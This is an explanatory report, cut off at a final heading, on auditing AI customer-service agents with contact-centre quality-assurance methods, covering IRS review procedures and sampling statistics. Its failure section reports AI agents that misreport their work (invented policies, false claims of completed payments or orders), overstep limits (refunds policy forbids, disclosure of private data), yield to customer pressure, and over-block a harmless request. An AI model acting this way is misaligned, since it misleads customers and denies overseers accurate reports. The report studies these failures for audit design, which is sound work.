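# Contact centre quality assurance as a way to audit AI agents at scale

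## How contact centres check their agents, and why AI agents raise the question

A contact centre is the part of a company or public body that answers customers by telephone, chat and email. Most centres check their human agents through quality assurance (QA), in which reviewers listen to some conversations and score them against the organisation's standards and legal duties. COPC's *Contact Center Quality Assurance* (2022), a survey of more than 900 executives that the consultancy ran in late 2021, found that 92% of organisations had a QA programme. Many centres have since started using AI agents for the same work. These language-model systems talk to customers and can also act for them, for instance by issuing a refund, and managers have to decide whether the existing checks are adequate for them.

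Private companies rarely publish their review procedures. The US tax agency, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), publishes its own in great detail, which makes it a good example of QA. It is also very large. Its staff answered more than 28 million calls in the 2025 fiscal year, according to *Taxpayers Continue to Experience Customer Service Issues When Calling Certain IRS Telephone Lines* (2026) by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), the IRS's watchdog.

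### One call, from recording to monthly report

When a taxpayer calls the IRS about a refund that has not arrived, an announcement warns that the agency may monitor or record the call. Software then records the whole conversation. Under the IRS's *21.10.1 Embedded Quality (EQ) Program for Accounts Management, Campus Collection, Campus Examination* (2024), it also captures the human agent's screen on a random tenth of calls, including up to an hour of research after the caller hangs up. On those calls, a reviewer can see which records the agent opened as well as hear what the agent told the caller. The system normally erases a recording after 60 days, but keeps it for 18 months once a reviewer has filed an evaluation form.

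Two groups might pick this call for review. A central quality office, separate from the call sites, reviews calls that an algorithm draws at random from all the operation's calls. Reviewers at the site draw a second set. The IRS's *1.4.16 Accounts Management Guide for Managers* (2026) requires at least four reviews a month for every human agent in this scheme, counting telephone calls and letters together. For human agents outside it, the team manager does at least two.

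The site reviewer then has three business days to score the call, according to the August 2023 edition of the quality chapter, the IRS's *21.10.1 Embedded Quality (EQ) Program for Accounts Management, Campus Collection, Campus Examination*. The scorecard sorts its items into five categories:

- customer accuracy: the caller got the right answer and the right resolution;
- regulatory accuracy: the human agent followed steps that law or regulation requires;
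- procedural accuracy: the human agent followed the agency's internal steps;
- professionalism: the human agent communicated well;
- timeliness: the human agent resolved the matter efficiently.

The score in each category is the number of items marked correct divided by the number that applied. If 180 customer-accuracy items apply across a batch of calls and reviewers mark 171 of them correct, the batch scores 95%. Reviewers look for the root cause of a mistake and count it once, so that several items are not marked wrong for the same mistake.

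The team manager, not the reviewer, gives the human agent the result. The manager must do so within 15 workdays of the call, or as soon as possible if the caller received wrong information. If either the manager or the agent thinks the reviewer got it wrong, the manager can ask the review team to reconsider, and a department manager can take the dispute one level higher. If the manager agrees with the reviewer, the human agent can attach a written objection to the file. The IRS is still revising these rules. In *Add Wording to IRM 21.10.1.9.6.1(5)* (2026), it told managers to replay the contact where possible, and to make sure the recording still exists, before contesting a score. Meanwhile, the manager of whoever made the error must have the taxpayer's case corrected by the next business day if the reviewer flagged it as urgent, and within five business days otherwise.

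Each month the site's quality programme manager sends talking points on scores, error trends and remedies to the site director and the managers below the director. Department managers separately tell team managers how many reviews each human agent received and what errors reviewers found. The agency instead uses the randomly drawn national reviews for its official ratings of accuracy, professionalism and timeliness.

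Practice in the wider industry is looser. In the COPC survey, 52% of executives reported using a mix of independent reviewers and supervisors, 32% an internal independent team alone, and 14% supervisors alone. Only 63% said conversations were selected at random. At a quarter of organisations, reviewers chose the conversations themselves, which could unintentionally bias the results. Reviewers are also few, with about two QA staff for every 100 human agents at a typical outsourced centre.

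### One score, three jobs

Managers use QA scores to coach individual staff, to show that the organisation obeyed the law, and to estimate how good the service is as a whole. A sample that suits one of these purposes can be useless for another.

The IRS keeps the reviews it uses for coaching separate from those it uses to estimate accuracy. Its managers may not use the national reviews to appraise an individual, and the IRS does not combine managers' reviews with the national accuracy rates "in any way". Coaching reviews can give a misleading error rate because they are not spread in proportion to calls. Every human agent gets roughly the same number however many calls they take, and people in difficulty get more, up to 12 extra a month for someone on a formal improvement plan. Suppose a team of ten handle equal numbers of calls. Nine of them get four reviews each and make a serious error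 in 5% of calls. The tenth is on an improvement plan, gets 16 reviews and makes a serious error in 30% of calls. The team's true error rate is 7.5%, but the pooled reviews would on average show nearly 13%, because the tenth agent accounts for almost a third of them.

Averages are a poor way to measure legal compliance. A call with 19 of 20 items correct scores 95%, even if the failed item is the identity check required before the human agent reads out someone's tax details. Many scorecards therefore include critical errors, any one of which fails the whole conversation. Under COPC's industry standard, organisations should measure critical errors separately for harm to the customer, harm to the business and breaches of compliance. In COPC's survey, 74% of respondents said they measured all three.

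When a single quality score serves every purpose, people start trying to raise the score itself. The research firm Gartner reported that 71% of service leaders in 2023 called their quality score an important metric. Gartner's *A New Way to QA* (2024) adds that pursuing high scores leads QA teams to focus too much on whether staff followed procedure, at the expense of more useful findings.

### What an AI agent is

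An AI agent in a contact centre combines a large language model with instructions, a knowledge base and tools that the company supplies. The model is software that developers train on vast quantities of text, and it generates a reply piece by piece from the text it is given. The instructions are written in ordinary language and cover matters such as which refunds the company allows and when to hand over to a person. The knowledge base holds help articles and policy documents, and a search step fetches the passages that look relevant to the customer's question. The tools connect the model to other systems, such as the order database or the payment service.

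Suppose a customer calls an AI agent to ask for a refund on a late parcel. In a common design, software first turns the speech into text. A language model then receives its instructions, the conversation so far, any passages from the knowledge base and a list of the tools it can use. It produces either a reply to the customer or a tool call, which is an instruction to another system, such as a request to look up the order. The company's software carries out the tool call and adds the result to the model's input, and the model runs again. A later tool call may issue the refund. The conversation leaves two records: a transcript of what each side said, and a system record of what the AI agent looked up and changed. These may not match. For example, the transcript may contain a promise of a refund when the system record shows no payment.

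Much of the IRS routine makes sense only for human agents. Four reviews a month per agent is a sensible quota when hundreds of people share the calls, but one AI agent may take all of them, and the same quota would then mean four reviews a month for the entire service. Instead of a coaching talk within 15 workdays, somebody edits the AI agent's instructions or swaps the model, which affects every later conversation. One correct edit can replace retraining a whole floor of people, but after a wrong one, everyone who asks the same question may get the same bad answer. Reviews from before the change also describe a version that is no longer in use.

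Many companies will find out in their contact centres whether AI agents work. *Customer service shifts toward agentic AI* (Veiga, 2026) quotes the analyst Bob Laliberte, who considers contact centres an ideal proving ground because the volumes are large, the labour is expensive and failures are highly visible.

Suppliers of QA software already sell single systems for checking both human and AI agents. In January 2026 Calabrio announced a product that it says applies a shared quality framework to both and lets the buyer adjust the criteria for each. In February it added ready-made scorecards for both, described in Calabrio's *Omni Agent Quality Scorecard Templates* (2026). Cisco's *Webex AI Quality Management* (2026), also from January, promises automatic analysis of 100% of interactions, with AI agents "within the same quality framework used for human agents". The testing company Cyara offered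 to score live conversations, "not samples", in a September webinar advertised as CMSWire's *Proving AI Agents are Ready for Customers* (2026). These are all suppliers' claims about their own products. Cisco describes its automatic scores as consistent and unbiased, though it also lets human evaluators change them. Neither Calabrio nor Cisco published an error rate for the scoring with these announcements, so a buyer cannot tell from them how many bad conversations would pass.

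### What an audit has to deliver

Routine QA helps an organisation manage its own service, but an audit has to satisfy someone who doubts the organisation's word. A June 2026 report by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) is an example of such an audit with human agents. TIGTA staff listened to 200 recordings of calls to two IRS lines, made between mid-February and mid-May 2025, and found that 52 of the callers (26%) had not received quality service. The lines took 3.8 million calls in that period, so TIGTA estimated that about a million taxpayers had not received quality service, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *About a quarter of callers to two IRS lines got poor service*.

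Such an audit first provides an estimate of how often failures occur, with a margin of error. If TIGTA's 200 calls were a simple random sample, the margin would be about six percentage points either way, small enough to show that the problem went beyond a handful of bad calls.

An audit of AI agents also has to detect individual serious failures, and the same sample is nearly worthless for that. TIGTA listened to about one call in 19,000, so it would almost certainly have missed a single call in which a human agent disclosed a taxpayer's file to a stranger. If an AI agent can move money or change an account, one action that company policy did not allow in that case may matter more than a one-point change in its average score.

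Recordings also give outsiders evidence they can check, so TIGTA did not have to rely on IRS scores. *Data Used to Report Toll-Free Telephone Quality Are Reliable* (2006), a Treasury audit of the scores themselves, found the national phone evaluations generally valid and reliable but faulted the IRS for not documenting its internal controls. Outsiders can only check what has been kept, and after 60 days the recordings left at the IRS are mostly those that someone inside the agency had already picked out. To audit an AI agent, an outsider would also need the system record and details of which model and instructions were running on the day of the contact.

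Public auditors have begun to ask for this kind of measurement. On 18 June 2026, eight days after reporting on human agents, TIGTA recommended that the IRS develop a way to measure the accuracy of the chat applications in its collection service (Glover, 2026, *IRS Should Analyze Chatbot Applications, TIGTA Says*).

### The argument to be tested

Companies that extend their QA to AI agents rarely spell out their reasoning. It would be roughly that they review the AI agent's conversations as they review their staff's, and the scores are good, so the AI agent is serving customers properly and within the rules. That conclusion depends on five premises.

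1. A sample represents the rest. Microsoft's *Turn Human Feedback into a Reusable Quality Bar for AI Agents* (2026) imagines a team that reviews 50 of the 10,000 conversations an AI agent handled in a week. The other 9,950 have to resemble those 50 in whatever respect the team cares about.
2. The scorecard asks about the failures that matter. Companies wrote their scorecards around the mistakes people make, and an AI agent may make others.
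3. Reviewers agree with one another, and they are right. Most centres hold calibration sessions, in which reviewers score the same conversation and settle their differences. Those can produce agreement, but a room full of reviewers can agree on a misreading of the refund policy.
4. The transcript holds the evidence. On voice calls, transcription errors can alter or drop words even when the text looks complete, which is the case for listening to the recording in Microsoft's *Audio Evaluation for Voice Agents* (2026). Even a perfect transcript does not show whether a refund went through.
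5. A machine can do the reviewing at full volume. This usually means an LLM judge, a large language model prompted to read each conversation and return a score.

The fifth premise, which suppliers promote, still depends on the first. A machine that reads every conversation doesn't need a sample to score them, but people do need one to find out how often the machine is wrong. They usually score a sample of the same conversations and compare the verdicts, which works only if the sample is representative and the reviewers are right. Reading every transcript also doesn't help with questions missing from the scorecard, or with a payment that appears only in the system record.

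## How AI customer service agents fail

Whether call reviews can work for AI agents depends on how the agents fail. Companies seldom publish their AI agents' mistakes, so the best-documented cases come from a tribunal ruling, a state register of data breaches and customers' public complaints. Researchers have also tested agents with simulated customers.

### Stating a policy that does not exist

An AI agent can tell a customer about a policy the company doesn't have. In the best-known case, on 11 November 2022, Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died that day, asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers could claim the reduced fare after travelling, within 90 days of the ticket's issue. This was wrong, and the reply linked to a page on the airline's site that ruled out such claims.

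Moffatt bought full-price tickets, applied for the refund on 17 November 2022 and emailed the airline a screenshot of the chatbot's reply on 5 February 2023. Three days later, 89 days after the chatbot conversation, an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot. The airline still argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot told people. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected that argument and ordered the airline to pay C$812.02.

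The chatbot's reply in the Air Canada case may not have been a hallucination, although commentators often cite it as one. A hallucination is a false statement that a language model generates as though it were fact. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the kind of chatbot it used, and an employee could have written the reply in advance.

In April 2025, an AI support agent for Cursor, an AI-powered code editor, invented a company policy. Some users had found that switching computers logged them out. The agent, signing as "Sam", told one user who emailed support that Cursor allowed "one device per subscription as a core security feature", as eWeek quoted it. A New York Times article reproduced by the AI Incident Database reported that several customers received the same false rule.

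Customers noticed the problem first because they compared their experiences on Reddit and Hacker News. A developer spotted the logouts on a Monday and Cursor had apologised by that Thursday, according to Creative Collaboration's *Company apologizes after AI support agent invents policy that causes user uproar* (2025). Some users had reportedly cancelled their subscriptions by then (Goldman, *A customer support AI went rogue*, 2025). A timing fault that created unwanted sessions on slow connections seems to have caused the logouts. Cursor's co-founder Michael Truell said that the company had refunded the developer who raised the problem and now labelled AI replies as such, according to Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*.

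Cursor's error probably surfaced in days because its customers were programmers who talk to each other online, whereas Moffatt was a single customer with a screenshot. There is no sign that either company's own reviews found the error. By July 2026, courts, regulators and insurers were making businesses bear the cost of answers their AI invented, according to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026).

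### Claiming an action that never happened

An AI agent can also tell a customer that it has done something when the system record shows otherwise. *HINTBench* (2026), a set of test cases for AI agents, gives the example of an agent telling a customer that it has submitted an order that is still a draft. Its definition of this failure also includes reporting success after a tool has returned an unknown outcome.

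Someone has to look up the real policy to catch an invented one. But when an AI agent falsely claims to have taken an action, *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) points out that the claim contradicts the agent's own tool records, which are already part of the model's input. A model can still misreport what those records show. In a booking task described in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), an AI agent clicked a "Pay" button and reported a message confirming payment, but no such message appeared in the tool's output. The agent then added events to a calendar using reservation details that no tool had returned.

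*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) measured how often AI agents falsely claimed success when they failed a task, using 9,876 runs of simulated customer service by models from eight families. In settings where only the agent could see and change the records, such as airline and retail tasks, 44–52% of failures included a false claim of success. Where the simulated customer could check the result independently, the share was 3%. The tasks differed in other ways too, so the customer's ability to check may not explain the whole gap. Still, the result suggests that false claims are likely to go unnoticed in practice when customers cannot check the outcome right away. A customer whose phone line is still dead knows at once that the repair did not work, but one who is promised a refund may expect to wait a week for it and hang up satisfied.

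### Forbidden actions, skipped checks and disclosed data

A forbidden action is a change to customer data or money that company policy does not allow. Suppose an airline does not refund its cheapest fares, and an AI agent refunds one. The tool call works, the customer is happy and the agent accurately describes what it did. Only someone who knows the fare rules and looks up the ticket will see the mistake. Researchers measure how often this happens by comparing the system records after a run with the records a correct run would have left.

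Some actions are allowed only after the customer has proved who they are. In March 2026 Meta released an AI support assistant for account problems, and hackers used it to take over Instagram accounts by asking it to send password reset links to email addresses that the system did not properly check. Meta's filing in the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) lists 20,225 people affected and dates the breach from 17 April and its discovery to 31 May, 44 days later. The true number may be lower because account owners may have done some of the resets themselves, according to SecurityWeek's *Meta Says 20000 Instagram Accounts Hacked via AI Tool Abuse*.

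The hackers shared the method on Telegram and advertised stolen account names for sale, and someone posted AI-generated images from the Obama White House's dormant account. A Meta spokesperson said the company had fixed the problem, but more users reported losing their accounts the next day, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta's AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*.

Meta said the support tool "worked properly" and blamed a bug in a separate piece of code. If so, the failed check took place outside the conversation, and a reviewer reading the conversations would probably have seen an ordinary request for a reset link and a normal reply.

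Disclosure of private information can be just as hard to spot, because the information is usually true. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that T-Tech built to answer questions about a scheme that pays customers for inviting friends. When an invited friend writes in, a tool may show the agent how much the inviter earned. If the agent repeats the amount to the friend, the answer is accurate but breaks the company's privacy rules. A reviewer who checks only whether the facts are right would pass it.

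### Giving in to the customer

Some customers push for things they are not entitled to, for instance by saying a supervisor has already promised them a refund. An AI agent yields if it grants the request because of the pressure rather than policy.

*Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (Ng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 2,500 scenarios built from real complaints on the social network X. Simulated customers revealed the details gradually, and the agents often offered compensation before they had enough information to understand the complaint. They did substantially better when they received all the customer's information at the start. Offering more money did not produce better service. Qwen3-32B offered 40% more than DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which had the best overall score for handling complaints.

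The simulated customers had genuine grievances, so the experiment did not measure how well the agents resisted fraud. But an AI agent that offers money before asking what happened would probably be easy to defraud with a made-up complaint.

### Misheard words and missing handovers

If a caller asks to pay 15 dollars off a balance and the speech recognition software transcribes it as 50, the AI agent may charge 50 dollars. The transcript will then show a request and a payment for the same amount, so a reviewer who does not listen to the recording will find nothing wrong.

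In January 2025 a customer asked Virgin Money's chatbot about merging two savings accounts "with Virgin Money". The chatbot told the customer not to use words like that and threatened to end the chat. A filter had apparently mistaken the bank's own name for an obscenity, according to freeCodeCamp's *That's Embarrassing* (2026).

An AI agent should hand the conversation to a person when it cannot solve the problem or lacks the authority to act. *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes a New Yorker who described yelling at a pharmacy's AI phone system for more than four minutes just to leave a message about a prescription. The complaint was an anonymous public comment to New York City, whose consumer protection department proposed new customer service rules in October 2026.

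AI agents also fail when they transfer customers too readily. In *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills*, Laskar, Singh and colleagues (2026) counted a transfer as a success only if it was appropriate. They used LLM judges to assess this because their automatic check of tool use could not.

Automation rates can make an AI agent look better than it is. Many companies count a conversation as automated if it closes without a human agent, which may include conversations where the customer hangs up in frustration. Stoianov and colleagues therefore also tracked repeat contacts. In their live test, the AI agent closed 80.8% of conversations without a human agent, but the rate of repeat contact within 48 hours was 28.9%. The scripted bot it replaced had done worse on both measures, at 63.3% and 34.1%.

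### Getting worse everywhere after an update

An update to an AI agent affects every conversation at once, and it can improve one aspect of the service while making another worse. Stoianov and colleagues trained one version of their AI agent by rewarding replies that addressed the customer's need and resembled those of the company's human agents. On 500 past conversations, the share of outcomes that addressed the customer's need rose from 59.1% to 72.4%, but the share of written answers with unsupported, distorted or rule-breaking content also rose, from 17.2% to 23.5%.

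When the team tried that version on live customers, human reviewers found critical errors in 2.8% of its conversations, compared with 0.9% for the version T-Tech eventually chose.

An AI agent can also get worse when the company changes something else but not the agent. A freeCodeCamp article describes a software company that released a new feature in April 2026 and forgot to update the database its support bot searched. The bot told a paying customer that the feature did not exist. When the customer objected, the bot replied that the company was "ripping you off". The story is second-hand, from a friend of the article's author, and the company is unnamed.

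### How these errors differ from human ones

A human agent who does not know the answer may pause, hedge or put the caller on hold, and reviewers who hear this can look more closely. Reviewers of AI agents lose this cue because a rule the AI invents usually reads exactly like a real one. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and as freeCodeCamp explains, a false continuation can score as highly as a true one. People can also bluff smoothly, so the cue works only sometimes with human agents.

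A company can test whether an AI agent is guessing by asking it the same question several times. If the answers differ in meaning, it probably is. freeCodeCamp suggests that this test might have exposed the Cursor bot, but the bot gave several customers the same false rule, so the test could have missed it. The test could also miss errors that come from a wrong article in the knowledge base, because the agent would repeat them consistently.

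The larger difference is that one AI agent can repeat the same mistake across all of a contact centre's conversations. If 100 human agents share 10,000 conversations a week equally, and 200 of those concern bereavement fares, an agent who has misunderstood the rule will misinform about two customers. An AI agent that handles all the conversations and gives the same wrong answer each time will misinform 200. This calculation overstates the risk when the AI agent's mistakes depend on chance or on the customer's exact wording, because those mistakes won't occur in every conversation. Repetition can also help an auditor, since an error that affects 200 conversations is easier to find than one that affects two.

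Repairing an AI agent is also different, because someone first has to work out which part of the system failed. Meta had to repair code outside the support tool, whereas the unnamed software company had to update a database. Cursor's labels are useful because they show customers that a machine wrote the reply, but they do not prevent another invented policy. A company also has to find the customers who have already received the wrong answer. This should be easier with an AI agent if the company keeps all the transcripts, because it can search them for the false statement.

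### Whether human agents do any better

AI failures alone are weak evidence about whether customers would be better off with human agents, who also invent policies and skip checks. People answered the IRS calls in which TIGTA found so much poor service. Moffatt also phoned Air Canada on the day of the chat and spoke to a human agent about bereavement fares. The tribunal saw no evidence that the agent said whether customers could claim the fare after travel.

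Comparing AI agents with human agents requires error rates for both on the same work, and such data are scarce. Stoianov and colleagues come closest to providing them. Reviewers at T-Tech commented on 674 answers by AI agents, and the researchers turned the recurring complaints into 14 yes-or-no checks. They then applied the checks to an intermediate version of their AI agent and to the replies human agents had given in the same conversations. Ten of the 14 checks flagged the AI agent in more than 5% of conversations and significantly more often than they flagged the human agents.

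The comparison behind this poor result was biased against the AI agent. The checks came from complaints about AI answers, so they covered the mistakes AI agents were known to make, and nobody drew up a matching list from human mistakes. The researchers also trained later versions to avoid the ten errors, so the result does not describe the AI agent that T-Tech released.

In the same study, only 74.8% of the factual claims in the human agents' replies were fully supported by the AI agent's knowledge base and tool records. The rest were not necessarily made up, because human agents could consult records that the AI agent could not. About half of the unsupported claims concerned customer details that were missing or incomplete in the AI agent's records.

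After release, T-Tech's reviewers found errors of some kind in 12% of 13,615 consultations by the AI agent. In an earlier sample of 722, they found critical errors in 0.7%. No equivalent figures are available for human agents.

A fairer test would assign customers at random to human or AI agents and have reviewers score both without knowing which was which, as far as the wording allowed. Stoianov and colleagues compared their AI agent with the old scripted bot this way, and reviewers found at least one error in 9.3% of the AI agent's interactions and 25.9% of the bot's. The test did not include human agents, so it does not show whether T-Tech's AI agent makes more mistakes than its staff.

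## How many conversations are reviewed and what a sample can show

T-Tech could report error rates for its AI agent because reviewers had checked thousands of the agent's conversations. Contact centres usually check far fewer conversations per human agent, and there is little good data on how many.

### Review rates

The most detailed breakdown dates from March 2013, when 115 people were polled at a webinar on quality monitoring. Robinson reported the results for the trade site Call Centre Helper in *Most Contact Centres Monitor Less Than Six Calls Per Agent Every Month*. Of those who answered, 7% monitored at most one call per human agent per month, 34% two to four, 26% five or six, 19% seven to ten, and 14% eleven or more, so two thirds reviewed six or fewer. The site's founder, Jonty Pearce, mentions a survey with a different result in Call Centre Helper's *Determining the Right Number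 of Calls Analysed*. The most common answer in that survey, from 36%, was more than ten.

Recent sources mostly give percentages. Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System*, write that reviewers check "typically less than 5 percent" of interactions. They wrote the paper at Observe.AI, which sells QA software, and they give the figure as background without measuring it. *Evaluate 100% of Service Interactions With Auto QA*, an undated Gartner page promoting a report on automated scoring, gives a usual range of 2% to 5%, also without data.

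The Tokyo software company Flyle surveyed 230 contact centre managers, and more than 60% said they evaluated less than a tenth of their monthly interactions (*Majority of Organizations Fail to Evaluate Over 90% of Operator Interactions*, 2026).

Staff give higher figures. Solidroad, another QA supplier, surveyed 500 full-time support staff and published the results in the Star-Telegram in June as *81% of customer support agents say most conversations are never reviewed*. Of those surveyed, 37.4% said reviewers checked 10% or less of their conversations, and 43.6% said between 11% and 50%. The headline figure combines the two groups, so it includes people who thought reviewers checked as many as half. Staff may also be guessing, because they may only know about reviews they get feedback on.

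Coverage may be rising. In Scorebuddy's *Quarterly QA & CX Intelligence Pulse* (2026), based on 600 industry professionals, 74% of teams had increased coverage in the previous three months, but the company's summary does not include their starting levels.

The number of calls reviewed per person is hard to compare with the share of calls reviewed, because people handle different numbers of calls. Verint's *QM Assessments* (2013) uses the example of a human agent who takes 70 calls a day, or 1,400 in a four-week month. Six reviews would cover 0.4% of those calls, and covering 5% would take 70 reviews. For someone who handles 200 long and complicated calls a month, six reviews would cover 3%.

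Most of the 2026 figures come from companies that sell automated scoring, and these companies benefit if manual review seems to cover too few conversations. Still, all the percentages except those from the staff survey suggest that most centres review less than a tenth of their conversations. None of these sources gives a separate rate for AI agents.

### How centres choose conversations

In a simple random sample, every conversation has the same chance of review, so the failure rate in the sample is a fair estimate of the overall rate. According to Rosage's *The Evolution of IRS Telephone Quality Measures*, the IRS had offered free telephone help since 1965 but only began sampling real calls this way for a national estimate in 1997.

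At first, IRS managers sat next to their staff and listened, so staff could take more care than usual. Managers later listened remotely, but they still reported very high accuracy, which conflicted with the findings of Congress's audit office. From 1988 a central team also phoned in with invented tax questions. Staff often learned to recognise these testers. The testers could also only ask about tax law, because an invented caller has no tax account to look up.

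In 1997 a central IRS site in Philadelphia started monitoring real calls as they came in. The sample still missed some calls because nobody at the site worked between midnight and 2 a.m., when just under 3% of calls arrived, and reviewers lost track of any call transferred to another site. The IRS planned to solve both problems by recording every call.

Many companies can sample only some of their calls because they don't record the rest. ContactBabel's *Quality & Call Recording* (2026), a survey of 215 UK contact centre managers, found that a third of those with call recording used it for only some of their calls. Records of an AI agent's work could have similar gaps, for instance if the company uses a different system to store what happens after a handover to a human agent. Someone also has to be able to check how the company drew the sample. TIGTA's *Actions Are Needed to Strengthen the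 National Quality Review System* (2013), a review of tax audits conducted by post, warned that the IRS could not be sure its quality results were statistically valid if nobody could verify the selection process.

Many centres instead set a quota of reviews for each human agent. COPC's standard requires at least one a month per person, and at least one a quarter for each type of contact they handle. In its survey, 88% of executives said they met the monthly minimum. Practitioners in the Call Centre Helper discussion named anything from four calls a month to 50 or 60. One of them, J Gatenby, had never heard a strong reason for any particular number. A quota ensures that everyone gets coaching, but Gartner says that reviewing a set number of calls per person "yields limited insights".

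Targeted selection means reviewing conversations that are likely to contain problems, such as those that led to a complaint or in which software found a certain phrase. ContactBabel argues that most of the benefit of QA comes from studying the best and worst calls, which a small random sample will probably miss. Targeting finds more failures per hour of work, but it cannot give a failure rate for all conversations. If 40 of 200 conversations that led to complaints contain a serious error, reviewers still don't know how many of the other conversations do. Selecting by complaint also misses failures that please the customer, such as a refund that company policy did not allow.

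### The chance of catching a failure

Suppose that a share p of all conversations contain a certain failure, and a reviewer checks n of them at random. Each one is free of the failure with probability 1 − p, and all n are free of it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of seeing at least one failure is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n.

This assumes that the sample is a small part of the total and that reviewers recognise every failure in it, which they don't. Drake Software's *Audit says IRS Phone Stats Don't Tell the Whole Story* describes an audit of IRS reviews from early 2018, which found that reviewers had misjudged the accuracy of 7% of tax-law calls and 4% of account calls. If reviewers spot only half of the failures, p in the formula has to be halved.

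The table shows the chance of finding at least one failure when reviewers make no mistakes.

| Conversations reviewed | Failure in 1 of 100 | Failure in 1 of 1,000 | Failure in 1 of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.9% | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| 50 | 39% | 4.9% | 0.5% |
| 400 | 98% | 33% | 3.9% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% | 10% |
| 3,000 | over 99.9% | 95% | 26% |

A manager who reviews five calls a month has a 4.9% chance each month of catching a mistake that a human agent makes in one call out of a hundred. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 300 reviews, or five years at the same pace.

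Larger samples also miss rare failures. If a company handles 100,000 conversations a month and reviews 1% of them, it has a 63% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 1,000 conversations. The chance falls to about 10% for a failure that occurs once in 10,000, which would affect about ten customers that month. The company would have to review about 26,000 conversations to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of those ten failures.

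Gatenby points out that about 400 random calls are enough to measure a contact centre's average performance to within five percentage points, and the size of the centre makes almost no difference. In the 2003 fiscal year IRS staff handled more than 55 million calls, and the agency's margins of error for tax-law and account calls were both below one percentage point, according to Rosage. But a sample of 400 has only a one-in-three chance of including a failure that happens once in 1,000 conversations.

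Most centres can't review enough conversations to estimate one person's average score reliably. Verint calculated that a manager would need 65 reviews a month for a human agent who takes 1,400 calls. Its post combines the margin of error and the confidence level into a single setting, though they are separate choices. The margin is how far the estimate may be from the true average, and the confidence level is how often the method stays within that margin. Verint's formula with 65 reviews gives a margin of ten points at 90% confidence, so an agent who scores 85% could have a true average anywhere from 75% to 95%. A margin of five points at 95% confidence would take about 300 reviews, more than a fifth of the agent's calls that month.

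### What a clean sample shows

Finding no failures in a sample does not prove that failures are rare. Medical researchers face the same problem when nobody in a drug trial has a particular side effect, and they use a shortcut called the rule of three. If none of n patients had the side effect, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its rate is about 3/n.

The shortcut comes from the probability that a sample of n conversations contains no failures, which is (1 − p)^n when the failure rate is p. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the highest failure rate at which a clean sample would still occur one time in 20. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so p is approximately 3/n. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives a formula for confidence levels other than 95%; at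 99%, for example, the 3 becomes about 4.6.

A company that finds no failures in 1,000 randomly chosen conversations can rule out a failure rate much above 0.3%. If it finds one failure, that upper limit rises to about 0.47%. For a company that handles 100,000 conversations a month, a 0.3% rate would mean failures in 300 of them. In a hypothetical example from Microsoft, a team reviews 50 of an AI agent's 10,000 weekly conversations. The team could find no failures in those 50 even if about 6% of the rest, or roughly 600 conversations, contained one.

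The limit is the worst rate that fits the evidence, and the true rate may be far lower. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that side effects that never appeared in trials can look more common than they are when drug companies use the rule to classify them. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* restricts the rule to samples of more than 30 and advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm. Very small samples need the exact calculation, which gives a failure rate of up to 45% for five faultless calls.

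### One AI agent in place of a hundred people

Suppose a centre with 100 human agents reviews five conversations a month for each of them, 500 in total. One AI agent then takes over all the work. If the centre keeps its quota of five per agent, it will review only five conversations a month and have a 4.9% chance of noticing a fault that affects 1% of conversations. The company has to decide instead which failure rate it wants to detect and calculate the number of reviews from that.

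The centre does much better if it keeps all 500 reviews and chooses them at random from the AI agent's conversations. It then has a 99.3% chance of catching a fault that affects 1% of conversations, and if all 500 are faultless, it can rule out a fault rate much above 0.6%.

Five hundred random reviews would measure average performance about as precisely for the human staff as for the AI agent, but the staff average can hide one person who makes many more mistakes than the rest. If that person gives a wrong answer in a tenth of calls, five reviews of their calls will probably miss the problem. At the same error rate, 500 reviews of the AI agent will turn up about 50 examples, probably enough for someone to see what they have in common and look for the cause.

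Reviewers can pool results only if the conversations came from the same system. A company may use one set of instructions for billing and another for returns, or run a different model on the telephone than in chat. If it is also trying out a new version on 5% of conversations, a random sample of 500 will contain about 25 from that version, and 25 faultless conversations are compatible with a failure rate of up to 11%. Reviewers therefore need to know which model, instructions and tools each conversation used.

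### Faults that depend on the request

The detection formula treats a failure as equally possible in any conversation, but an AI agent's failures often depend on what the customer asks. Suppose that one customer in 5,000 asks about bereavement fares, and the AI agent states the wrong rule every time. In a month of 100,000 conversations, 20 customers get the wrong answer. A random sample of 1,000 has only an 18% chance of including any of those 20 conversations, but a reviewer who knows the fare rules would find the fault by reading one of them.

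Reading one such conversation would be much less useful with human agents. If ten of the 100 people in a centre had misunderstood the rule, a reviewer who picked one bereavement call at random would hear the mistake only one time in ten. Reviewing a few conversations for every kind of request is therefore a better use of time with an AI agent than with a large human staff. This advantage shrinks only slightly if the AI agent's answers vary, because five reviews have a 97% chance of catching an answer that is wrong half the time.

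A company can sort conversations by the types of request it knows about, but it is hard to list every type because customers also ask things nobody expected, and the wording of a request may matter as much as its subject. Conversations that do not fit any category need their own share of the reviews.

### Sampling by type of conversation

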